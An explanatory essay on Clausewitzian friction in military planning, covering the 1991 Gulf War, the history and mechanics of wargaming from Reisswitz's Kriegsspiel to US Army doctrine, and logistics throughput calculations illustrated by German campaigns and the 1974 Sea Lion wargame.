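# Military wargaming and friction: how concrete planning tests abstract plans

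## Friction, or why simple plans are hard to carry out

In military theory, friction means the many small difficulties that make real action fall short of the plan. The Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz gave the word this sense in *On War*, published in 1832, the year after he died. Even when planners' maps, timetables and lists of men and equipment are all correct, a plan can go wrong when people try to carry it out. Armies have developed several ways of finding such failures early, of which the wargame is the best known.

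The ground attack that ended the 1991 Gulf War shows the problem. The American-led coalition wanted to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait and destroy the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. The plan could be drawn on a map as two arrows. US Marines would attack towards Kuwait City to hold the Iraqis in place, while two army corps that had moved hundreds of miles inland unnoticed would attack from the west and destroy the Guard.

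In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Barry Watts (2004) describes what happened to the timing. The army corps had allowed seven to ten days for their part. The Marines had learned in January how the Iraqis fought and had replanned to reach Kuwait City in three days, so the timings of the two parts of the plan no longer matched when the attack began. It opened at 4 a.m. on 24 February, with the heavy armoured units due to start a day later. By 8.40 there were reports of demolitions in Kuwait City, a sign that the Iraqis were preparing to leave. The coalition brought the heavy units' start forward to 3 p.m., but that evening one corps commander halted until daybreak, contrary to the intent of the theatre commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf. The Iraqis began to withdraw on the night of the 25th, though key ground commanders had expected them to stand and fight. The weather was among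 the worst of the campaign. By the fourth day Schwarzkopf did not know where his leading units were.

The coalition still won overwhelmingly. But on 1 March 1991 about 840 Iraqi tanks were outside its control, at least 365 of them from the Republican Guard. In October 1994, Guard units that had escaped threatened Kuwait again, and American forces had to return. No single mishap accounts for this, and most of the mishaps were of a kind that any experienced officer would recognise.

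### Clausewitz's chapter

Clausewitz first used the word "friction" about his own army, in a letter to his future wife in September 1806, less than three weeks before Napoleon's armies crushed the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt. He wrote that the Prussian army had three commanders-in-chief and two chiefs of staff, and that his teacher Scharnhorst faced "constant friction with the opinions of others". Some military writers at the time hoped to turn war into a branch of geometry. Dietrich von Bülow claimed in 1804 that victory was nearly certain if lines from the two ends of an army's base met at its objective at an angle of 90 degrees or more. Clausewitz replied, Watts recounts, that in Bülow's own historical examples armies had won some campaigns from a bad base and lost others from a good one.

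Clausewitz's mature argument about friction is in Book I, chapter 7 of *On War*. "Everything is very simple in War," he writes, "but the simplest thing is difficult." His main illustration is a civilian journey. Towards evening, a traveller expects to finish the last two easy stages of his day's journey, four or five leagues along a high road with post-horses, the hired horses that travellers changed at each station. At the last station but one he finds no horses, or very bad ones. Then come hills, bad roads and a dark night, and he is glad to reach the next station and its miserable lodgings. His route was right and each setback was ordinary, but he had no way of knowing which ones he would meet.

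People underestimate how hard an army is to manage because they picture it as a machine. Clausewitz points out that even a disciplined battalion, whose commander answers for the execution of his orders, is still a number of men, and the least important of them can cause delay or disorder. Friction in a machine occurs at a few points, where an engineer can find it, but in an army it occurs everywhere and is subject to chance. Fog can stop a battery from firing at the right moment or a report from reaching the general. Rain can turn a battalion's three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Danger and physical exertion make all of this worse.

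Clausewitz compares acting in war to moving in water. Even walking is difficult in water, and in war people of ordinary ability cannot keep up even an ordinary standard. He likens a sound theorist to a swimming teacher who has pupils practice strokes on dry land, where the motions look absurd to anyone who forgets about the water. Theorists who have never been in the water teach only how to walk, which everyone already knows. Clausewitz bases his largest claim on this comparison, that friction is the only concept that broadly distinguishes real war from war on paper.

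Clausewitz advises a general to understand friction so that he can overcome it where possible and not expect precision that it makes impossible. A general with an iron will can force his way through the obstacles, but he damages his own army in doing so. Clausewitz also does not admire a general who is overawed by friction.

### Thirty vehicles

Clausewitz put no numbers on the battalion, but a little multiplication shows how his argument works. Suppose that a column of 30 vehicles must leave at 5 a.m., that each vehicle is 98% likely to be ready, independently of the others, and that the column has orders to wait for all of them. The chance of leaving on time is 0.98 multiplied by itself thirty times:

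0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

Even with reliable crews, a column of 30 vehicles, each with a 98% chance of being ready on time, leaves late nearly every other morning. If five such columns must meet at a crossroads, the chance that all five set out on time is about 5%. If the crews are tired and each vehicle's chance drops to 95%, a single column's chance of leaving on time falls to about 21%.

It would be hard to solve this problem through better maintenance. For the column to leave on time nine mornings in ten, each vehicle would have to be ready about 99.65% of the time, which means cutting failures from one in 50 to about one in 285. Without better maintenance, orders that let the column leave with one vehicle missing would raise its chance of leaving on time to 88%, and orders that allowed two missing would raise it to 98%. The plan is fragile because it requires everything to work at once, and a planner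 can calculate this at a desk.

The result also depends on the assumption that vehicles fail independently, and a freezing night flattens many batteries at once. In the extreme case, where all 30 vehicles start or fail together, the column leaves on time on 98 mornings in 100 and does not leave at all on the other two. Whether the trucks and roads can then deliver enough supplies is a separate calculation.

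### Fog, chance and the enemy

Officers tend to say "fog and friction" together, but the two are different problems. Fog is uncertainty about such things as where the enemy or one's own units are. Friction can make the column above late even when everyone knows exactly where every vehicle is. Kiesling (2001) uses "fog of war" to show how readers expect to find famous phrases in *On War* and so find them even where they are absent, since the fog in the chapter on friction is literal weather.

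Chance is an accident nobody could have calculated, such as rain on the morning of the attack. Friction in the narrow sense is resistance inside one's own force, and it explains why rain on one battalion holds up three others. The enemy's choices are a third source of difficulty. Friction begins in one's own vehicle park, before first contact with the enemy, which Helmuth von Moltke, later head of the Prussian general staff, considered the limit of reliable planning. In 1991 the coalition faced all three at once. The Iraqis withdrew, the weather was bad, and the coalition lost track of units and had conflicting timetables.

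Clausewitz caused part of the confusion himself. Watts points out that he used "friction" both for the resistance inside an army and for the whole gap between plan and reality, which is the more common use. He also gave two lists of what produces that gap. One contains danger, exertion, uncertainty and chance, and the other contains danger, exertion, information and friction itself. Danger impairs a person's ability to think and act through the threat of death or mutilation, and exertion impairs it through exhaustion. Uncertainty leads to wrong judgements and weakens the resolve to act. Clausewitz's 1812 essay for the Prussian crown prince is more concrete. Its eight causes include the difficulty of supply, the fact that an army is never as strong as it looks on paper, and the temptation to abandon a good plan once the battlefield is in view.

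### Better machines, and the other side's friction

Watts, a retired US Air Force officer who had worked on the official survey of the 1991 air campaign, was arguing against a hope common in the 1990s. Admiral William Owens and others expected that sensors and networks would soon let a commander see nearly everything of military importance in an area of battlespace 200 nautical miles on a side. Coalition forces in the Gulf War already had some of the best equipment in existence. Yet on the war's second and third nights, low cloud over Baghdad caused more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft to fail or be aborted. On the third day, crews of another aircraft type abandoned sorties because they could not find their refuelling tankers.

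His deeper reasons do not depend on any one war. The first is that people under stress can absorb only so much information, however much data they are given. The second is that the information needed for a decision is scattered across places, times and people. The third is that small differences can grow into large ones, which he supports with a model that James Dewar, James Gillogly and Mario Juncosa built at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The model has two sides, Blue and Red, the usual names for one's own side and the adversary. At each step Blue loses one soldier for every 2,048 that Red has, and Red loses one for every 512 that Blue has. Each side calls for reinforcements when its losses or the ratio of forces cross a set threshold. The researchers started Blue at 500 soldiers and varied Red's starting strength from 700 to 1,800. Red won with as few as 884 soldiers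 and lost with as many as 1,623, and between those strengths the winner changed surprisingly often as Red's starting force grew. These reversals generally disappeared when the researchers fixed the reinforcements in advance instead of letting them depend on the state of the battle.

The result is striking because the model contains no fog or luck, but its makers warned against assuming that real battles behave the same way. Watts treats the result as suggestive and goes further than they did. He argues convincingly that friction will not vanish. His case that it has not shrunk is weaker, because it rests on comparing 1991 with the German conquest of France in 1940 by two measures that he offers only as rough indicators: how fast each side decided and how many workable options it had left. He also accepts that satellite-guided bombs may finally ease the problem of weather over the target.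 In *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, Gardner (2024) writes that newer sensors, networks and autonomous systems appear to reduce some kinds of friction, amplify others and perhaps add new ones.

Watts thinks the difference between the two sides' friction is what counts. John Boyd, the American fighter pilot and theorist, complained in the margins of his copy of *On War* that Clausewitz wanted to overcome friction but never asked how to magnify it for the enemy. Spinuzzi (2015) quotes the same charge from the slides of Boyd's briefing "Patterns of Conflict". Watts thinks Boyd was right, except that *On War* contains a few hints of the idea.

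Garard (2023), in *Reconsidering Clausewitz on Friction*, argues that Boyd misread the concept. She says friction is a condition, not an object, and describes the relation between a person's own plans and actions, so nobody can unleash it on anyone else. She adds that a commander who is unsure of his own force has little reason to be confident about his effect on another. Yet she grants that an adversary can create situations that induce more friction, which leaves a disagreement mostly about where to direct effort. On that practical question, the events of 1991 support Boyd. The Iraqi air force planned to sit out the bombing in hardened shelters, but coalition aircraft began destroying the shelters one by one. Two Iraqi brigades that tried to move south under cover of night never reached the Saudi border.

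### Does the word explain anything?

Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, read a draft of Watts's study and objected that the concept covers too much of war to be a precise tool for analysing any of it. The way the term is used supports his objection. Watts counts a mismatch between ends and means as friction, which puts the American troubles in Iraq after May 2003 in the same category as a missing tanker aircraft. Knezevic (2025) redefines the term to include hybrid warfare and cyber operations. If every failure can be attributed to friction, and every success to a commander's skill in overcoming it, the concept explains neither. Watts's forecast that friction suppressed by technology in one area will balloon in others, often in ways nobody can anticipate, has the same defect, because it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

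The historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure friction. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017) summarises his work, which began with the fact that small units suffer higher casualty rates than large ones. Part of the reason is exposure, since a company of 200 has a far larger share of its soldiers in the front line than an army group of 100,000. But the company's exposure is only about seven times greater, while its casualty rate in intense combat can be up to 70 times greater. Dupuy attributed the remaining factor of ten to friction, which builds up as units combine and keeps weapons from doing as much damage as they could in theory. He also found a steady pattern in earlier eras.

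The pattern may well be real, but it is less certain that friction explains it, because Dupuy used that name for whatever exposure did not account for. Other factors could explain the remainder. For example, a company in intense combat is by definition heavily engaged, while an army group always has quiet sectors.

A testable version of the idea would have to make predictions beforehand. In the column example, a planner can use maintenance records to forecast how often a column will start late, then compare the forecast with the log. Clausewitz's chapter also implies that plans in which many parts must work together should fall further behind schedule than plans of the same length with few such parts. The delay should grow with danger and fatigue, and it should be smaller for experienced units than for new ones. If the records showed no such differences, this version of the idea would be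 wrong.

### Practising on dry land

Clausewitz held that nobody can learn friction from theory, only from experience. He allowed that peacetime manoeuvres could train officers' judgement if they were realistic enough, and armies have since added other substitutes for experience of war.

In an exercise, real forces or staffs practise procedures. Thirty crews might get up in the dark and try to start their engines, for example. In a rehearsal, the people who will carry out a single chosen plan walk through it, often over a model of the ground. Two of them may discover that they both expect to use the same bridge at six o'clock. In a tabletop exercise, people in assigned roles discuss how they would respond as a scenario unfolds, without moving any forces.

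A wargame also uses no real forces, but it models a conflict in which the decisions of opposing players shape what happens next. One group plays Blue and another plays Red, while a control cell of umpires, also called White, runs the game and adjudicates, which means deciding the results of the players' moves. A wargame can show Blue's commander that Red does not intend to wait where Blue's plan needs him to. It is much less likely to reveal a flat battery, because the column on the board leaves on time unless the rules include a chance of delay.

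## How a wargame works, move by move

In a wargame, nothing on the map moves until a player orders it to. "Cross the river at dawn and take the ridge" is good enough for a briefing, but an umpire needs to know which unit goes, by which road and at what time before moving a counter. Players often learn the most while answering those questions, before the enemy has done anything.

### One turn at a river

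In an invented example, a Blue brigade stands 10 km south of a river 80 metres wide. Red has blown the bridges, and Blue must hold a ridge on the far side by noon. The control cell gives each team a written situation that contains only what that team would know. Blue's scouts have seen some infantry on the far bank. Red's players know that the infantry is a single company and that their tank battalion is waiting two hours' drive to the north.

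Blue's first order says that the brigade will cross at the mill at dawn. The control cell hands it back, because the brigade is several units and they cannot all do the same thing at once. The second draft is better:

| Unit | Order | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Infantry battalion | Cross at the mill in assault boats and hold the far bank | 5 a.m. to 6.30 |
| Engineers | Bridge the river at the mill | Ready by 8.30 |
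| Tank battalion | Drive up the mill road, cross the bridge, take the ridge | At the mill by 8, on the ridge by 11 |

An umpire asks which engineers. The brigade's engineer company has the boats but no bridge. The only bridging company belongs to the division, the next headquarters up. That company is busy at another brigade's crossing 20 km away until 8 a.m. At 20 km an hour it reaches the mill at 9 and needs two hours to build the bridge. The tanks therefore start crossing at 11 instead of 8.30 and reach the ridge at 1.30 p.m., an hour and a half after the deadline.

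There is also only one road to the mill. The tank battalion has 120 vehicles, and if each takes up 50 metres of road, the column is 6 km long. Under the draft order, it would be standing on that road from 8 o'clock, waiting for a bridge, and would block the trucks bringing the bridge up behind it. Blue's commander asks for the bridging company earlier, and the umpire who plays the division refuses. So, before any shots have been fired, he decides to keep his tanks in a wood beside the road until the bridge trucks have passed, and accepts that he will be late.

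Red's players, in another room, order their tanks to drive to the mill as soon as anyone reports a crossing there. The control cell now has both sets of orders and moves both sides on a map that neither team can see. The boats start at 5. Red's company reports them at 5.10, the umpire lets the message take twenty minutes, and the Red tanks leave at 5.30. They arrive at 7.30, three and a half hours before the first Blue tank can cross. Blue's players learn of the Red tanks only when their infantry can see them.

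Then the umpire adjudicates. Blue's infantry are in stone buildings with anti-tank missiles, and under the rules they have a two-in-three chance of holding, a roll of one to four on an ordinary die. He rolls a three, so they hold but lose a quarter of their strength. At 9 a.m. the control cell writes each side a new situation. Blue has a foothold, enemy tanks within sight of the bridge site, and bridge trucks just arriving. The Blue commander has to decide whether to build the bridge under fire, and the next turn begins with that order.

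After the last turn, both teams see the umpire's map for the first time and review their decisions. A good review separates results that depended on chance from those that didn't. The infantry's stand at the mill depended on one roll, which had a one-in-three chance of going the other way. The missing bridge had nothing to do with the dice, and Blue's staff can check it by telephoning the division.

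### The Prussian game

Most parts of that turn are two hundred years old. Earlier German war games descended from chess. *Europe's Earliest Kriegsspiel?* (Wintjes, 2015) describes one that the Brunswick mathematician Johann Hellwig published in 1780 to train young officers. Its board had terrain but was divided into squares, and a piece that came within range of an enemy piece took it, so a player could work out the result of every attack in advance.

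Georg von Reisswitz, a lieutenant in the Prussian guard artillery, broke with this in 1824. His *Kriegsspiel* ("war game") used real topographical maps at a scale of 1:8,000 (12.5 cm to the kilometre), and the umpires moved the action forward two minutes at a time. Heinemann (2024), in *Kriegsspiel dice*, explains how the umpires limited what the players knew. The two teams came into the room in turn, and each saw only the parts of the battlefield visible from its command post or reported to it. Officers on the same side could communicate only by written dispatch, and the umpires held each dispatch for as long as a courier would have needed to ride the distance.

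A courier riding at 12 km an hour takes twelve minutes, or six turns of the game, to cover 2.4 km. In that time, infantry marching at 75 metres a minute will have moved 900 metres from where the commander last saw them. An order that was right when he wrote it may tell them to attack a village they have already passed.

Reisswitz settled combat with five special dice, wooden cubes with printed paper faces, each for a different ratio of strength. Die I was for equal forces and gave either side a 50% chance of winning, while Die V was for odds of four to one. The umpire chose a die based on the ratio, then adjusted the choice for the ground, the situation and the types of troops. A unit with a three-to-one advantage started with Die IV, but bad enough conditions could move it down three places to Die I, cancelling its advantage in numbers. The face rolled showed whether the loser fell back,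 retreated in disorder or fled. A beaten unit could neither attack nor defend itself for a time.

He gave two reasons for leaving results to dice. First, soldiers misjudge distances and vary in how agitated they are, so the same unit in the same position does not always perform equally well. Second, if results were fixed, players would calculate the best attack and have no need to keep a reserve. The second reason is better because it concerns the plan as well as the battle. A commander who knows his attack will work does not have to say what he will do if it fails.

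Reisswitz based the effects of fire on weapons test results that Scharnhorst, Clausewitz's teacher, had published in 1813, but players found the casualties far too high. A group of officers began reworking the rules in 1826 and published a supplement in 1828. Muskets and cannon do more damage on a test range than in battle, a difference that Trevor Dupuy later attributed to friction.

The Prussian army issued the game to its regiments in 1824 and soon made it compulsory. Its units avoided winter manoeuvres in those decades, so Wintjes thinks many officers probably spent more time at the game table than on the training ground. Other European armies took up the game only after Prussia and its German allies beat France in 1871.

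### Tables or judgement

The rules made the game hard to run. Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a Prussian staff officer, complained in 1876 that newcomers could not follow the dice and loss tables, and proposed letting an umpire decide what happened instead. Wargamers call his method free *Kriegsspiel* and the older one rigid *Kriegsspiel*.

A free game is quicker and easier to learn, and an experienced umpire can rule on things that no table covers. If Blue's players at the river want to float their tanks across on barges from the mill, he can decide whether it works and continue the game. The outcome then depends on his judgment. Julius Naumann objected in 1877 that players would see an umpire's decisions as biased and that dice would prevent this. There was also a shortage of umpires with combat experience.

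Rigid rules treat everyone alike, and a player who doubts a result can look it up. But they are slow, they cover only what their author thought of, and they go out of date. The Prussian infantry used seven rifle models between 1824 and 1888, and each change in firepower made the old loss tables less accurate.

Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, collected the 18 surviving sets of rules that she knew of, from 1824 to 1903, and found that 16 use dice. One, from 1903, leaves the choice to the umpire, and only one, from the same year, does without dice. Histories of the subject nevertheless mostly assume that free play replaced dice from the mid-1870s. Henning suggests that this mistake may have arisen from Jakob Meckel's rules of 1875, which mention dice so rarely that a reader who skims them could think he had dropped them. Meckel stresses the importance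 of dice several times, but mostly refers readers to earlier authors for the details.

Both tables and umpires can be wrong, but errors in a table are easier to correct. A bad table is wrong in the same way every time, so someone can compare it with real battles and fix it, as the officers of 1826 did. A biased umpire makes a separate mistake in each decision, and nobody can trace it unless he has to give his reasons. This is a good argument for at least starting from a table when a game will influence a real plan, and for recording when and why the umpire departed from it.

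### The wargame inside a staff's planning

American staffs today wargame a plan while they are still writing it. Their planning manual is the U.S. Army's FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022), and a companion guide for staffs, *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), covers the wargaming step in detail. The staff usually drafts more than one possible plan, each of which the Army calls a course of action, and plays each against the enemy's expected plan before the commander chooses.

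A staff first has to decide how to use its time. The guide allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to lay out the starting positions, another 30 to 45 minutes for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each turn after that. In three hours, a staff can therefore play four or five turns of one course of action. A brigade's turn normally covers six to eight hours of fighting, so those turns cover roughly the first day or day and a half. If the staff splits the three hours among three courses of action, it can set up and play just one turn of each, and only if everyone works quickly.

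The staff gathers around a map. If Blue is attacking, its officers begin with the action. Each says what his unit will do that turn, how and why, and what orders and reports it will send. The intelligence officer, who plays the enemy commander, then describes the reaction. In the third step, the counteraction, Blue revises that action in light of the enemy's response. The leader of the game then decides what happened, using the Army's method, which in effect combines Reisswitz's with Verdy's. He usually starts with a calculator that compares the two sides' combat power and estimates casualties, and he corrects the result by judgement for such things as morale. For effects on civilians or the ground, he relies on judgement alone.

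A recorder enters everything in a synchronization matrix, a large table with a row for each unit and a column for each step of each turn. Other rows cover the weather, the enemy, civilian reactions and the decisions the commander will have to make. The guide's sample matrix for a brigade gives engineer units their own rows. A staff that filled in such a matrix for the river crossing would have to record that the bridging company was working for someone else between 5 and 9 a.m. The same column would also show two units on the mill road at the same time.

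Several of the guide's tips help keep those entries accurate. The guide recommends having a liaison officer or planner from each unit speak for it, because an officer from the bridging company, for example, knows where the company is. It ties turns to clock times because people interpret "from the start of the attack" differently. It also advises against filling in the whole matrix beforehand, because when the plan changes, the old entries remain and spread the error.

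Staffs do not always work out the details that matter. The U.S. Army's *Defining Conditions for Success* reports from the National Training Center, where American units practise large battles, that units seldom specify what must be true before they cross the line where the attack starts. Battalion headquarters often do not know how ready their own companies are, and the attack runs into friction at the line or soon afterwards. The article recommends writing these conditions into the wargame's notes. At the river, one condition would be that the bridge trucks have passed the wood before any tank moves onto the road.

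This kind of wargaming is good at finding clashes between Blue's own units, and its stated purpose is to improve the plan by coordinating actions in time and space. It is a weaker test of the plan against an enemy, because Blue may revise its move after seeing Red's response, which a real enemy would not allow. The guide tells the intelligence section to try to win, and everyone else not to get frustrated when that section plays well. But the guide also suggests that the leader hear the enemy's plan before the game starts, to avoid surprises. A truly independent adversary requires a different arrangement, called a red cell.

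Some officers doubt that staffs can do even this much. *21st Century Operations and the Art of War Gaming* argues that doctrine implies a game so thorough that its result can go straight into an order, and that no headquarters above a battalion can manage this. A soldier who designs such games, writing in a U.S. Army publication, proposes varying the detail by starting with basic rules for movement alone, to which a staff can add modules for obstacles, logistics or drones when it needs them. The choice of modules then matters, because a game with only movement rules might have let Blue's tanks cross the river on time.

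### What a designer has to decide

Wargamers still argue about what counts as a wargame, as Bae (2022) notes in *Forging Wargamers*. Peter Perla, the American analyst whose *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) is a standard work, listed the parts of a game, and his list helps a designer more than that argument does. For each part, the designer has to make a decision that a vague idea for a game leaves open.

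| Element | What the designer has to specify, with the river as an example |
|---|---|
| Objectives | What the game is meant to find out or teach: can the brigade be on the ridge by noon? |
| Scenario | The starting positions and missions, and what each side knows about the other |
| Database | The facts and figures: the width of the river, the length of the tank column, where the bridging company is |
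| Models | How those figures produce results: how long a bridge takes to build, or how likely infantry are to stop tanks |
| Rules | The order of play and what players may do and see: when orders are due, how late messages arrive |
| Players | Who takes which role, and with what experience: a real bridging officer, or someone reading from a card |
| Analysis | What observers write down, and how they will get from their notes to an answer |

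The designer should set the objectives first, since the other elements follow from them. If the objective is to find out whether a real brigade can cross a real river, the designer needs the true position of the bridging company. If the database lists only "engineers: one company", the players will build their bridge at 8.30 without learning whether the real company could. If the objective is to teach young officers to write clear orders, the designer can invent the company and put it wherever it causes the most trouble.

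The analysis is the part of a wargame that designers are most tempted to put off until the game is over. The US Naval War College's *War Gamers' Handbook*, by Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues, reports that several staff there concluded that this was too late. They now write the plan for collecting and analysing data into the game's design. If someone at the river assumes that the brigade owns a bridge, the players will have fixed the mistake before the first boat leaves. Unless somebody has the job of noting who made it, it may never come up in the review.

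### Teaching, discovery and analysis

The same crossing could serve different purposes. In a teaching game, the result is what the players learn to do. A lieutenant can learn to ask who owns the bridge even if the game gets its building time wrong. But players do have to understand why things happened to them. James Sterrett, who runs simulation education at the US Army's staff college, complains in his foreword to Bae's volume that computer games often hide the reasons, so players see that the plan failed but can't learn from why it did.

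A game for discovery suits a problem that its sponsors cannot yet state clearly. It may produce only a question nobody had asked, such as what happens when two brigades need the division's only bridge on the same morning. Playing the game once is enough to raise such a question, which someone can then investigate. Free adjudication works well in these games because a rulebook covers only what its author foresaw. The Berlin garrison's officers may have been doing something similar in 1847, when they played Prussia's first strategic wargame, on a hypothetical war with Austria. Wintjes thinks such games may have influenced planning for the real war with Austria in 1866.

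An analytical game starts with a specific question and has to produce evidence about it. The Naval War College's designers ask players to play to win and hold them to their decisions throughout the game, because otherwise the game would record choices whose consequences the players never had to face. Even so, Burns and colleagues admit that the hard part is turning the results of an artificial game into advice for a real commander.

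Analysts learn more by bringing in new players than by replaying the same game many times. If they replayed the fight at the mill a thousand times, Blue's infantry would hold in about 667 of them, but only because the designer wrote a two-in-three chance into the rules. To check that figure, they would have to study real fights between infantry and tanks. If ten different Blue commanders play the crossing and eight of them send their tanks up the mill road ahead of the bridge, the analysts have learned something about commanders that was not in the rules.

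## Checking a plan against trucks, tons and time

Suppose the Blue brigade reaches its ridge at 1.30 p.m. and holds it. By evening its tanks need fuel and its infantry need missiles, all of which must come up the mill road and over a single bridge. A wargame that stops at nightfall or leaves out supply won't show whether the trucks can bring enough. Staffs check this with a logistics feasibility analysis. They estimate the force's daily use, calculate how much the transport system can deliver each day (its throughput), and find the distance at which deliveries fall below use.

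### Demand, and the chain that has to meet it

In the winter of 1941–42, analysts in Washington tried to estimate the supplies the German army in Russia was using. The CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* describes their method. They multiplied men by a daily ration, horses by a ration of hay and grain, and vehicles by the distance they drove and the fuel they burned. For ammunition, they started with the number of rounds the US Army expected each type of weapon to fire in a day of active combat. They used that figure for heavy fighting and adjusted it for other kinds of action. Then they reconstructed the campaign, partly from the *New York Times*, to count how many days each division had spent in each kind of action.

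They calculated that an infantry division in heavy fighting needed 1,364 tons of supplies a day, including 1,145 tons of ammunition and only 34 tons of food. The ammunition figure later proved much too high. Ammunition was always going to be the hardest to forecast because its use depends largely on what the enemy does, while soldiers eat about the same amount every day.

1914-1918-online's *Transportation and Logistics* describes a First World War supply chain that ran from base ports along railway lines to railheads, the stations where the trains unloaded. From a railhead, wagons or trucks take the supplies to the units. The chain can deliver only as much as the stage with the least capacity can handle. If a port can unload 6,000 tons a day but the railway runs ten trains a day carrying 400 tons each, 4,000 tons a day reach the railhead, and adding cranes at the port would only leave more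 supplies waiting on the quay.

Beyond the railhead, a planner can estimate the trucks' throughput with one formula:

T = N × a × p × H ÷ (2d ÷ v + L)

The figures in this table are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Tons delivered per day | to be found |
| N | Number of trucks | 400 |
| a | Share of trucks available, the rest being under repair | 75% |
| p | Payload of one truck | 5 tons |
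| H | Working hours per day | 16 |
| d | One-way distance from railhead to units, so 2d is the round trip | varies |
| v | Average speed | 25 km/h |
| L | Loading and unloading time per trip | 4 hours |

With 300 trucks running, one full lift is 1,500 tons. Dividing the hours in the working day by the hours a truck needs for one trip gives the number of trips per day.

| Distance | Hours per trip | Trips per day | Tons per day |
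|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 4 + 4 = 8 | 2 | 3,000 |
| 150 km | 12 + 4 = 16 | 1 | 1,500 |
| 350 km | 28 + 4 = 32 | ½ | 750 |

The trucks can therefore supply a force that needs 1,500 tons a day only out to about 150 km. The force can go further for a while on the supplies it carries, but it will use them faster than the trucks replace them.

To find the limit directly, a planner can turn the formula round, writing D for the tons that the force needs each day:

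d = (v ÷ 2) × (N × a × p × H ÷ D − L)

This version shows which improvements help most. Doubling the trucks to 800 raises the limit from 150 km to 350 km, but halving the loading time raises it only to 175 km. Mud that slows the trucks to 20 km/h reduces the original limit to 120 km, and hard driving that cuts truck availability from 75% to 60% reduces it to 110 km. Repairing the railway is often the best answer, because every kilometre of working track extends the limit by a kilometre. The formula leaves out traffic jams and enemy action, which both lower the real limit.

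### Two German advances that outran their railways

In the winter of 1905–06 Alfred von Schlieffen, the outgoing chief of the German general staff, wrote a memorandum on how to beat France. A very strong right wing would swing round the French army and destroy it in about six weeks, before Germany turned on Russia. His successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, carried out a version of this plan in August 1914. The right wing had the furthest to march, and each day took it further from working railways.

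The historian Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War* is the best-known study of how such armies supplied themselves. As *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* (2021) summarises it, the armies of 1914 depended on railways in a way that those of 1870 had not. The Germans could take most of their food from the French countryside, but they could not forage for shells, fuel or spare parts. Railways were slow to build and easy to demolish, so an army that relied on them had more trouble the further it advanced into hostile territory.

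Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Van Creveld did not think shortages lost the battle of the Marne, where the French and British stopped the advance in September, but he thought the Germans could not have gone much further even if they had won. Others hold that the right wing ran disastrously short of ammunition and that poor supply planning was instrumental in its defeat. Some also doubt that Schlieffen ever meant his memorandum as a plan for war. On either view of the Marne, the plan had a supply problem that a staff could have found at a desk. But the general staff kept its deployment plans from the chancellor, the foreign office, the navy and Austria-Hungary, so few people could look for the problem and nobody outside the staff could object.

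Before Operation Barbarossa, the German invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941, the army's staffs calculated how far trucks could supply the advance. The quartermaster general, Eduard Wagner, expected his trucks to support a first advance of several hundred kilometres, after which the armies would have to pause while the railways caught up. Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, had told General Friedrich Paulus to turn an early draft into a workable plan, and Paulus tested it in map games at the end of 1940. The games also included a long pause for supply before the attack on Moscow. Paulus worried about what would happen if German intelligence had underestimated the Red Army, but *Paulus Develops Marcks Plan*, a critical account of his work, calls his follow-up feeble. The planners accepted the pause but assumed it would do no harm, because they expected to have destroyed most of the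 Red Army by then.

Halder's diary, which the CIA article quotes at length, records what happened to the transport. The plan allotted trucks that could carry about 67,000 tonnes in total, but a quarter of that capacity was out of action by 10 July, less than three weeks into the campaign. Planners had expected each railway battalion to convert 20 km of the wider Russian track a day. On 2 August, however, Halder blamed the poor rail service mainly on a shortage of Russian locomotives and wagons, and on the bad repair of those the Germans had. Towards the end of July, 30 to 40 trains a day were arriving for all three army groups, and on 7 August he noted that they needed 58. In fifteen days that month the armies used 340 trainloads of ammunition, or about 23 a day, not counting food and fuel.

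Russel Stolfi disagreed that supply ruled out an earlier attack on Moscow. A forum thread, *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, quotes his argument that the Germans had converted the railway as far as Smolensk by the end of July and could have supported a drive on Moscow before the middle of August. The drive would have needed converted track, but the track alone does not show that the Germans could have supplied it, because the number of trains also depended on locomotives and crews. By November Hitler had come to agree with the quartermasters. Halder recorded him saying that railway performance would determine the objectives for 1942.

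The American analysts concluded that the Germans had suffered temporary and local shortages but no general one. This was fairly accurate, although their numbers were very inaccurate. They credited the railways with 275 supply trains a day, when Halder's September average was 59. For part of August they put ammunition use at 66,000 tons a day, while Halder's figures imply about 8,200. The analysts had overestimated both demand and capacity by a factor of four or five, so the errors largely cancelled out. Comparing demand with capacity could not have exposed these errors, but comparing the estimates with a real army's needs might have. The analysts had allotted one infantry division in heavy fighting nearly twice the 700 tons a day that Paulus later asked for by air for his whole force at Stalingrad, which was equivalent to ten divisions.

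### A game that supply decided

Operation Sea Lion was Germany's plan to invade England in September 1940. Hitler called it off, but in 1974 Paddy Griffith, a lecturer at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, ran it as a wargame. According to War History Online's *Operation Sealion*, British and German officers played their own sides from separate command rooms, with the known 1940 plans and previously unpublished Admiralty weather records. The umpires included the German fighter ace Adolf Galland.

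For the real operation, the Germans had collected 1,910 barges and similar vessels, many of which needed a tow. StrategyPage's *Incidents of War* recounts how the players used them. The first wave crossed on the night of 21 September behind minefields that kept the Royal Navy away, and parts of nine divisions got ashore. British cruisers and destroyers swept the Channel the following night, and by morning the Germans had lost roughly a quarter of their invasion vessels to enemy fire and the sea. On the 23rd they captured the port of Folkestone. They now had perhaps 90,000 men in England, but most units were still waiting for their second echelon, which the Royal Navy and worsening weather kept from sailing.

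The senior German players then held an angry meeting. The army demanded reinforcements, the navy pointed to the state of the Channel, and the air force complained that it was trying to cover the invasion while still bombing London. The player in Hitler's role sent a convoy from Calais to Folkestone and left the troops further west to fight on with what they had. British destroyers caught the convoy ten miles out and sank nearly two-thirds of its barges. The vessels that got through could unload only slowly in a wrecked harbour. The troops ashore had about a week's supplies, and the Germans evacuated 15,400 soldiers.

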